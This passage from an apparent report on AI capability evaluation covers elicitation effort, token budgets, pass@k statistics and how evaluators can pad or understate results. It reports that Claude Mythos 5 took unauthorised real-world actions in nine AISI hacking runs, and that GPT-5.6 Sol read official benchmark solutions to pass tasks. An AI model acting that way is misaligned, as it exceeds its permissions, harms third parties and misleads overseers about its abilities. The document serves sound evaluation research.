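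Companies' advance promises also vary. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. OpenAI scored 90% for justifying the thoroughness of its elicitation methods, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for taking account of later improvements such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds.

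These grades measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. OpenAI had the best score for its elicitation policy, yet its GPT-5 report did not link the techniques to particular tests. Someone assessing a negative result should check the framework for what the company promised, then look in the test report for evidence that it kept the promise.

Some disclosures in 2026 have been more concrete, partly because tests went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking test that AISI ran on Claude Mythos 5. AISI did 43 runs with internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of them, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. An evaluator could also publish the number of runs, the tools and the safeguards for any negative result.

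Records that list only the intended settings can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Claude that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A settings sheet copied from the test plan would have listed no internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases but missed some, which it discovered only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

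### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them set their own standard for elicitation. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. Breaking a precise promise about elicitation may therefore be costly, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep the wording vague or make no promise.

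New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these duties in itself requires a particular level of elicitation. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework will have little to check on elicitation if the framework doesn't mention it.

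### Do the duties run ahead of settled practice?

Industry objected to the EU's demands while the Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and compute would go far beyond norms that are still evolving. At the time, companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. The paper argues instead for a variety of methods, including outside research after release and rewards for people who report faults. It also warns that requiring a fixed share of engineering hours for risk work would lock in current methods when companies should be developing better ones.

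The final text of Appendix 3.4 is more flexible than what the paper demands, which makes the duty easier to comply with but harder to enforce. It calls for "adequate" access and budgets, lets developers take security risks into account, and gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum.

The objection is reasonable when applied to rules on how much time and compute developers must give testers, because nobody can yet work out the right number of days or tokens for a new kind of test. It is much weaker against a duty to report what they provided. A company can disclose that its testers had nine days and $40,000 of compute even if experts disagree about whether that was enough, and experts are unlikely to settle that question until companies publish such figures with their results. Research after release is also useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

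### Sensitive details and outside attestation

Publishing a full account of elicitation could help attackers, for example by revealing a prompt that gets past a model's refusals or a scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also hold back details because of their commercial value.

STREAM handles sensitive details through attestation, in which the developer leaves them out of the public report and gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute. The third party checks them, and the report includes the third party's statement on how rigorous the elicitation was. Much of an effort record doesn't need to be withheld, because the number of runs, the token limit and the days worked give an attacker very little help.

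Attestation also replaces evidence with someone else's opinion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, and she worries that talk of auditing and verification has got ahead of the science. Elicitation has the same problem. A statement that a team "followed best practice" is of limited use if experts haven't agreed what best practice is, and other researchers can't learn from details they never see.

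Still, outsiders who have seen the withheld material can reach a different view from those who have not. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. They read the internal version of the risk report, while the public had a redacted one. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

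Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring more than the reviewers did. Missing elicitation details could mislead readers in the same way, for example if a public report gave a low score and only the internal report showed that a third of the runs had crashed.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it. The reviewers disclosed this and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any of their conclusions. But if a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones the developer tolerates, and it won't know how many were vetoed.

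METR's next review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had different terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone who attests to a developer's elicitation should have at least these rights, and should disclose which logs they saw and whether the developer could have blocked the statement.

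## Compute spent on each task

Compute is the easiest part of an effort record to measure, because testing software counts tokens automatically. The count is easy to misread, though, because ten million tokens may be more than enough for one task and far too few for another, and two evaluators who report the same total may have counted different things.

The counts differ because the model in an agent rereads the whole conversation at each turn. It then writes some reasoning and usually a command, and gets the command's output back. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has read about 10 million. An evaluator who counts only what the model wrote would report fewer than 200,000 tokens for the same run.

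AISI's *Setting Limits*, a guide to the institute's open-source testing software Inspect, describes limits on all tokens, on output tokens alone, or on a weighted mix, such as all output tokens plus a tenth of input tokens. Any of these can be reasonable, as long as the evaluator records which one they used.

### What to record

For each run, the record should give:

- the token limit, and which tokens count towards it
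- the tokens the run actually used, split into new input, re-read input and output
- the model's reasoning setting, and any limit on reasoning within one turn
- limits on turns, on clock time, on the time for a single command and on cost
- how the scaffold handled a conversation too long for the model to read at once
- whether the evaluator told the model its budget
- the cost in dollars, including any experiments the model ran
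- why the run stopped

The reason a run stopped is especially important when the result is negative, because when a run hits a limit, Inspect ends it and scores it, nearly always as incorrect.

Published results often omit the limits on tokens, time and turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 sources that reported scores or test set-ups for seven benchmarks. It found no token limit reported in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no turn limit in 57. Readers can't tell whether those tests had no limit or the limit went unreported.

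The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and the highest setting isn't always the best. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. When they moved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "extra high" on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each of these tasks only once per setting, so chance may explain some of the losses. Trying each task at the lowest setting first, then retrying the failures at the highest, did at least as well as always using the highest. If an evaluator has tried only one setting on the failed tasks, the obvious next step is to retry them at another.

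### Why a total says little

If an evaluator reports that a test used two billion tokens, the test could have been 40 runs of 50 million tokens or 2,000 runs of one million. In the second case, no run could have completed The Last Ones, the AISI practice attack described earlier, which takes at least 30 million tokens.

An average can hide how little compute went to the hard tasks. If a test has 90 easy tasks that used 11 million tokens each and 10 hard ones that used one million each, the average is 10 million. The model may have spent most of its budget re-checking answers it already had. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every reasoning setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

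A reviewer can check for both problems by asking for each task's token limit, the tokens used, the outcome, and an estimate of how long the task would take an expert. Reviewers should look at the failed tasks first, because the strength of a negative result as evidence depends on their budgets.

Longer tasks need far more compute than shorter ones. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared expert working time with the fewest tokens used in any successful run. The compute needed rose almost in proportion to the expert's time, though individual tasks varied a good deal. By AISI's rough figures, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most relevant to serious harm.

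Readers also cannot compare token totals between models. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### Capability curves

AISI recommends that evaluators report a capability curve, which plots the success rate against the compute allowed, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) considers a single score good enough when the curve flattens at a modest amount of compute.

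The shape of a curve doesn't depend much on how the evaluator counts tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, explains that counting re-read text only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. But an outsider checking whether a budget reached 30 million tokens needs to know what the evaluator counted.

McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, published the most thorough study of these curves in June 2026. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and added existing AISI data for ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks and five models on The Last Ones. Each model had five runs per cyber task and ten per task on the other benchmarks, where half of the runs included feedback on whether an answer was right.

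The token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run. All the non-cyber tests used the same simple scaffold, which replaced the early part of a long conversation with a summary and let the model submit more than one answer. The researchers did not tune the scaffold to each benchmark, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

They then compared the scores at these limits with those at the budgets that published tests usually allow. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

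| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
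| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained almost nothing in total, but its budget rose by only 37%, and per tenfold increase it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens added only a third of a point, at least in this scaffold. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak.

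The two large gains are uncertain. Each has a spread of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The measured gain depends on the starting budget. AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This doesn't conflict with the table, whose software comparisons start at 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. But a developer could mislead readers who don't check the starting budget by quoting the near-zero gain on SWE-Bench Pro to justify a limit of 1 million tokens.

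### Results in cybersecurity

In cyber tests, the gains continue at much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with the security company Irregular in early 2026. About 8% of AISI's tasks could not be solved with a limit of 10 million tokens but could be solved with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

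These long runs, at the limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators run many tasks several times each. An evaluator that stopped every run at 2 million tokens to save money should be able to explain why it couldn't afford longer runs on at least the hardest tasks.

Larger budgets also change the estimated "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

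AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps, need even more compute. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the 32-step range The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

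Newer models have since finished the attack, The Last Ones, when given up to 100 million tokens. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI expects that performance would probably improve further with a larger budget.

These cyber figures also start from different token budgets. The 8% figure for tasks compares 10 million tokens with 50 million, the time horizon compares 2.5 million with 50 million, and the range results compare 10 million with 100 million.

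MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that in every release period it examined, performance levels off past some number of tokens. An evaluator therefore needs a way to tell whether a test has reached that point.

### The slope test

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of how fast the score is still rising when the budget runs out:

growth at the cap = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀(2)

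The cap is the token limit. The divisor is about 0.301 because a doubling is about 30% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The result is how many percentage points the score would gain from ten times the budget if it kept rising at the same rate.

Suppose a model succeeds in 42% of runs by 25 million tokens and in 45% by 50 million. Its success rate is growing by 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 45% is only a lower bound. If the rate had risen by 0.1 points over the same range, the growth would be about 0.3 points per tenfold increase. The study's cutoff for weak growth is 1 point, which is a descriptive convention and not a proven threshold.

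By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. Three of the five models on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it couldn't get any further, and Mythos Preview apparently because it was already completing most of the attack.

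The test takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator doesn't need more runs. The logs record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so anyone who has them can count the successes before and after half the cap. This count is not quite the same as a separate test with half the budget because, as METR points out, an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to stop after a day. METR recommends telling agents their budget, though nobody yet knows how much difference this makes.

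Chance has a large effect on the result. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget gives growth of 0.7 points, and two give 1.3. A single run can therefore change whether a curve is classified as weak or continuing growth.

Smaller tests measure growth less reliably. Suppose none of an evaluator's 100 runs succeeds in the second half of the budget, so the measured growth is zero. If each run had a 3% chance of a late success, which corresponds to growth of 10 points, 100 runs would still show none about 5% of the time. The record should therefore give the number of runs and late successes as well as the slope.

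Scores of zero are the hardest case for the slope test, and they are common in dangerous capability tests. With a cap of 10 million tokens, every model would score zero on complete attacks on The Last Ones at both 5 million and 10 million tokens, so the slope would be flat. Counting completed steps solves this problem, because that number was still rising. If a task has no natural steps, the evaluator can run the slope test on easier tasks of the same kind, but this gives less direct evidence.

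### Padding

An evaluator could pad the token count by prompting the model to keep checking its work until the budget ran out, or by letting it retry a command that cannot succeed. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a report that Amazon employees padded their own counts by running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use.

Models often get stuck in loops by themselves, so loops are not proof of bad faith. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a second model ended a run when at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Of the SWE-Bench Pro runs without feedback, 92% ended this way and only 8% used up their 30 million tokens. The near-zero gain on that benchmark therefore doesn't show what most of the models would have done with the whole budget, and a record that listed only the limit would overstate the compute used.

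To check for padding, a reviewer can pick failed runs at random and read the last quarter of each transcript. Productive runs usually contain new commands, new error messages or a change of plan near the end. A program can also count repeated commands across all the runs. Billing records help confirm how many tokens a run used, but they don't show whether the model did anything useful with them.

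The split between input and output tokens can reveal another kind of padding. If a scaffold never shortens the conversation, the model reprocesses the old text on every turn, which adds millions of input tokens but very little work on the task.

### False plateaus

A flat performance curve looks like proof that the evaluator gave the model enough compute, so an evaluator under pressure has a reason to produce one. The simplest way is to combine a large token budget with a tight limit on something else. If a model has a budget of 50 million tokens but only 100 turns, and uses 20,000 tokens per turn, every run ends by 2 million tokens. The curve is flat from 2 million to 50 million because no run uses the extra tokens.

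Time limits can lower scores by accident. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write tasks for training other models and gave them 45 minutes. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead, its average score on the same 24 tasks rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The agents needed the time to try out their drafts and adjust the difficulty. A limit on clock time also includes time spent waiting for a busy server. Inspect can measure working time separately, although AISI warns that this count may be too low.

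Poor context handling has a similar effect. The models in the June study could read at least 200,000 tokens at once, and the scaffold summarised the early part of the conversation when the whole reached 130,000 tokens. A long run may fail if the scaffold has no way to shorten a conversation that gets too big. If the scaffold shortens it badly, the model may lose a password that it found 50 turns earlier and start again, using more tokens without making progress.

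The way the model spends its tokens can also create a plateau. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. When the model wrote several separate answers and kept the best, its success rate was 80% with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000. When it could instead revise its answer after feedback, the rate rose from 58% with 1,000 tokens to 93% with 5,000. Someone who saw only the first pair of results would have concluded that more compute didn't help.

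A reviewer can detect most false plateaus by asking what share of the failed runs ended at each limit, and how many were still going at half the token cap. If many runs hit a turn or time limit, the evaluator should rerun a sample of them without that limit. If the failed runs had long conversations, the evaluator should also try a different method of shortening those conversations. New successes would show that the set-up caused the plateau.

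Extra compute can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may use it to cheat. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the answers were sometimes in the project's history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solution on 16% of tasks at low reasoning effort and on 75% at extra high. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high fell from 77% to 59%. An evaluator who sees success rise steeply with compute should check some of the successes at high compute before reporting that capability has grown.

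### When a small budget is reasonable

A low budget doesn't always mean a weak test. AISI limits its cyber time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI says that the capped results understate what the models can do.

A score produced for comparison should not be used as evidence that a model lacks a capability. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Rerunning failed tasks without the cap is a small addition to any test with a low fixed budget.

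An evaluator may also save compute by doing fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeating a task when the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. It flags that more data is needed when the success rate appears to be below 1%, and it logs the reason for each stop. A test that used the tool might have a small compute total but a large budget for each run, which is another reason not to judge effort by the total.

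A small compute budget can be appropriate for a test if the concern is a person with only $50 to spend. A record that contains the whole curve of performance against budget is useful to readers who are concerned about different attackers.

### The minimum informative budget

AISI is working on a way to set what it calls a minimum informative budget. The evaluator would raise the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. Below that point, a failure may only mean that the evaluator stopped too soon. For example, an evaluator might try 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens on a sample of hard tasks, record which ones the model solves at each budget, and run the full test at the budget where the list stops growing.

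That level applies only to the model, tasks and scaffold the evaluator tried. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra compute, so a budget large enough for last year's model may be too small for its successor. The evaluator should repeat the exercise for each new model and include the results in the record.

Another way to choose a budget is to minimise the cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeed. AISI explains that this cost is high at small budgets, falls as the model begins to succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed anyway. The minimum is a good estimate of what an attack would cost a thrifty attacker. But this method doesn't work if no run succeeds, and a determined attacker will spend more than the budget it gives.

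Some attackers could spend far more than any evaluator. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) put the usual budget of a safety test below $100 and suggest that a state could easily spend $10 million. At AISI's average of $10 per run, $10 million would buy a million runs of up to 50 million tokens each. The researcher Noam Brown proposes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers' safety frameworks account for such spending by using curves of performance against compute.

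No test can cover that range, so evaluators will have to extrapolate. If a model scores 45% at 50 million tokens and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase, it would score about 55% at 500 million, provided the trend continues. AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of high-compute runs from runs that use less compute, but still lists the reliability of these methods as an open question. Until that is settled, evaluators should publish measured scores separately from forecasts.

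## Number of attempts and how success is counted

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a task in one run and solve it in the next with the same prompt, tools and token budget. Evaluators therefore need to try each task more than once and record how often they did. But "ten attempts" can describe three very different tests:

- The model starts the task ten times from scratch and remembers nothing of its earlier tries. These are independent runs.
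- The model starts once and may hand in ten answers before the run ends. These are repeated submissions.
- A person reads each failed try, rewords the prompt and starts the model again.

Independent runs show how much of a failure may be due to chance. Repeated submissions also test whether the model can correct itself, and rewording the prompt tests the person who rewords it as well as the model. Many reports omit the number of attempts. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 34 did not disclose the number of runs per task and 28 did not disclose the number of submissions allowed per run.

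### Pass@k

The usual measure for independent runs is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds. It can be much higher than a single-run score. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one run per problem and 70.2% with 100 runs per problem.

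An evaluator could estimate pass@k by doing exactly *k* runs and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to do a larger number of runs, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick only failures. Suppose one of ten runs succeeds and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 126 of them leave out the successful run, so pass@5 is 50%. For a whole test, the evaluator averages this figure over the tasks.

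Chen and colleagues show that calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts directly from the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. With an observed rate of 10%, this calculation gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In a dangerous capability test, the bias makes the model look safer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds the same bias in simulations and applies the correct formula to repeated attempts to get past a model's refusals (jailbreaks).

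The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that *n* is fairly large compared with *k*. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the formula when *n* counts something other than runs, such as the checks one piece of code must pass. Ten submissions from the same run don't count as ten runs either, because each builds on the last.

If no run succeeds, the formula gives zero for every *k*, whether the evaluator did five runs or five thousand. A negative result therefore needs a different calculation.

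### What zero successes prove

If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in each run, it fails all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the success rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If every run fails, the evaluator can put a 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were above this bound, the evaluator would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

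| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing an ability that works 1 time in 10 | Chance of seeing an ability that works 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If a model succeeds at a task in 1 of every 100 tries on average, five runs would all fail about 95% of the time, but someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues printed a sample problem with an even lower success rate, 0.5%. Five runs would solve it at least once 2.5% of the time, and 200 runs would do so 63% of the time.

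Reviewers should compare the number of runs with the number of tries an attacker could make. Even if the model fails all *n* runs, its true success rate could still be high enough for an attacker with *n* tries to succeed 95% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs many more runs than the attacker has tries. Showing that an attacker with ten tries would succeed at most 5% of the time takes about 584 failures in a row. AISI's long cyber runs cost $10 each on average, so this would cost about $5,800 for one task. A government institute could afford this for the few tasks that matter most, but probably not for every task in a large set.

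Adding up runs from different tasks does not make up for having few attempts at each one. If a model fails 100 tasks five times each, the 500 failures show with 95% confidence that its average success rate is at most about 0.6%. But its success rate could still be as high as 45% on one task and zero on the others, and success on one task may be enough to cause harm.

Partial credit gives more information per run. If an attack has six steps and the model has an even chance at each, it completes the whole attack in only 1.6% of runs. Five runs would probably show no complete attack, but they would show that the model can do many of the steps.

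The bound applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. If a broken tool makes success impossible, a thousand runs will fail and the calculated bound will be 0.3%.

### A test with four runs per task

Results on the benchmark SRE-Bench show what repeated runs add. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test reverse engineering, working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, so that no model could have seen them in training. They turned these into 262 program files, some with strong protection against analysis. Each file comes with six tasks, and a run counts as a full success only if the model completes all six.

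OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had four runs at each file, at its highest reasoning setting and with no cyber safeguards or budget limit.

| Successful runs out of four | Program files | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 191 | 764 |
| Three | 33 | 99 |
| Two | 23 | 46 |
| One | 13 | 13 |
| None | 2 | 0 |
| All files | 262 | 922 |

The model succeeded in 922 of 1,048 runs, so the success rate for one run is 88.0%. It solved 260 of the 262 files at least once, which gives a pass@4 of 99.2%. The formula for pass@k gives 95.3% for two runs and 98.0% for three.

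A test with one run per file would have recorded about 31 failures, but the model failed all four runs on only two files. Even for those two, four failures rule out only success rates above 53%. Repeated runs helped most on the hardest files. On 16 versions of a game written in the programming language Rust, the model's success rate was 35.9% with one run and 93.8% with four.

Run counts and token counts from one model are a poor guide to what another model needs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, averaged 241,500 output tokens per run and fully solved 55.8% of files with one run and 68.7% with four. GPT-6 Astra, at its medium setting, solved 72.2% with a single run of 34,200 output tokens, about a twenty-eighth of the older model's output over four runs. A reviewer who compared only effort would have thought the test of the older model was much stronger.

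Pass@4 can also overstate the danger, because a private grading program picked out the correct answers. On 69 of the files, GPT-6 Astra had both successful and failed runs, and a real user would have to work out which was which. This is easy for a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but much harder for someone with four different recipes for a pathogen, who might need months and scarce materials to try each one.

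Chen and colleagues measured this difference with a fine-tuned version of Codex. It solved 37.7% of problems with one try and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best of 100 answers. When they instead picked the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, it solved only 44.5%. Newer models may choose better. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that selected among answers recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

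### Several answers in one run

McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in each run and counted the run as a success if any was correct. They compared the success rate after the first submission with the highest rate the model reached later. The gain was 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

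Half of the runs included feedback on whether an answer was right. This feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the models made 90% of their gain within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they needed 12 or 13 to reach that point. On TerminalBench, they needed five with feedback and 14 without, perhaps because feedback helped them decide when to change approach.

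Whether an evaluator should give the model feedback depends on what feedback an attacker would have. A hacker can see whether a program works and try again, so a hacking test that allows only one submission and gives no feedback is harder than the real task. For open-ended questions whose answers nobody can quickly check, feedback from the grader gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have.

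The record should include how many submissions were allowed and used, any feedback the model received, and which submission was scored. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### One long run or several short ones

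An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them in one run or split them among ten runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices by reanalysing their existing runs. Averaged over six models, ten short runs were more likely than one long run to produce at least one success on every benchmark, but often only slightly.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens needed before ten runs did better |
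|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question. On the other three, where the model uses tools over many steps, short runs were worse until the total budget was close to the study's maximum. Each run needs enough tokens to make progress before extra runs are useful.

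Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into short runs, and some did worse. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all had a lower success rate with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse with short runs on TerminalBench. An evaluator who splits the budget because it worked for last year's model may underestimate a new one. For long hacking tasks, the safer choice is to make each run long enough first and then do as many runs as the budget allows.

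### Rewording between runs

A person who rewords the prompt after each failure runs a slightly different test each time. If ten wordings all fail, the bound for each wording is still 95%, because each was run only once.

Rewording a prompt can still reveal capabilities that repeated attempts miss. On SRE-Bench, the evaluators added one sentence explaining how the grader judged malware removal, and the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Only 64 of the 262 files involve malware, so if the whole gain came from them, the rate on those files rose by about 24 percentage points. The same sentence raised Claude Mythos 5.1's score by only 0.6 points.

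With four runs, Opus 5.5 solved 96.6% of files under the old wording and 98.1% under the new one, so repetition mostly made up for the old wording being unclear. More runs help only if the model sometimes guesses correctly what the prompt means. A useful record lists each wording in order, with its number of runs and successes.

### How a run count can mislead

The easiest way to pad a run count is to make the runs nearly identical. At a temperature close to zero, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, so 100 runs may be worth little more than one. The best temperature for a small version of Codex was 0.2 with one try and 0.8 with 100 tries, because variety helps when only one try has to succeed. An evaluator might therefore choose a low temperature to get the best single-run score, then keep it for the repeated runs without intending to pad the count. Reviewers should check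 the temperature and compare several failed runs at the same task. If the model ran the same commands in the same order each time, they should count those runs as one.

Another way is to do many short runs instead of a few adequate ones. With 400 million tokens, an evaluator could do 200 runs of 2 million or eight runs of 50 million. If all of them fail, the bound is 1.5% for the short runs and 31% for the long ones, so the short runs look like much stronger evidence, even if 2 million tokens is too few to finish the task. A reviewer should count only runs with enough compute to finish the task.

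Evaluators can also drop runs. For example, an evaluator might run a model five times, see a success, blame it on a fault in the set-up and start again. If the model succeeds in 10% of runs, a batch of five has a 59% chance of containing no success, and an evaluator willing to do up to three batches has a 93% chance of getting such a batch to report. Dropping runs is much harder for an evaluator who has committed to a list of runs in advance. If there is no such list, a reviewer can look for gaps in the run numbers and check whether the number of tokens billed matches the number in the reported runs.

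Some runs produce no usable result, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count them. In SRE-Bench's public tests, which left the models' safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of 262 files, mainly because it often refused. It fully solved 149, which is 82% of the gradable files but 57% of all 262. Spence and colleagues report the number of gradable files and warn that the scores are not success rates for the whole set. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures without saying so could make a capable model look much weaker.

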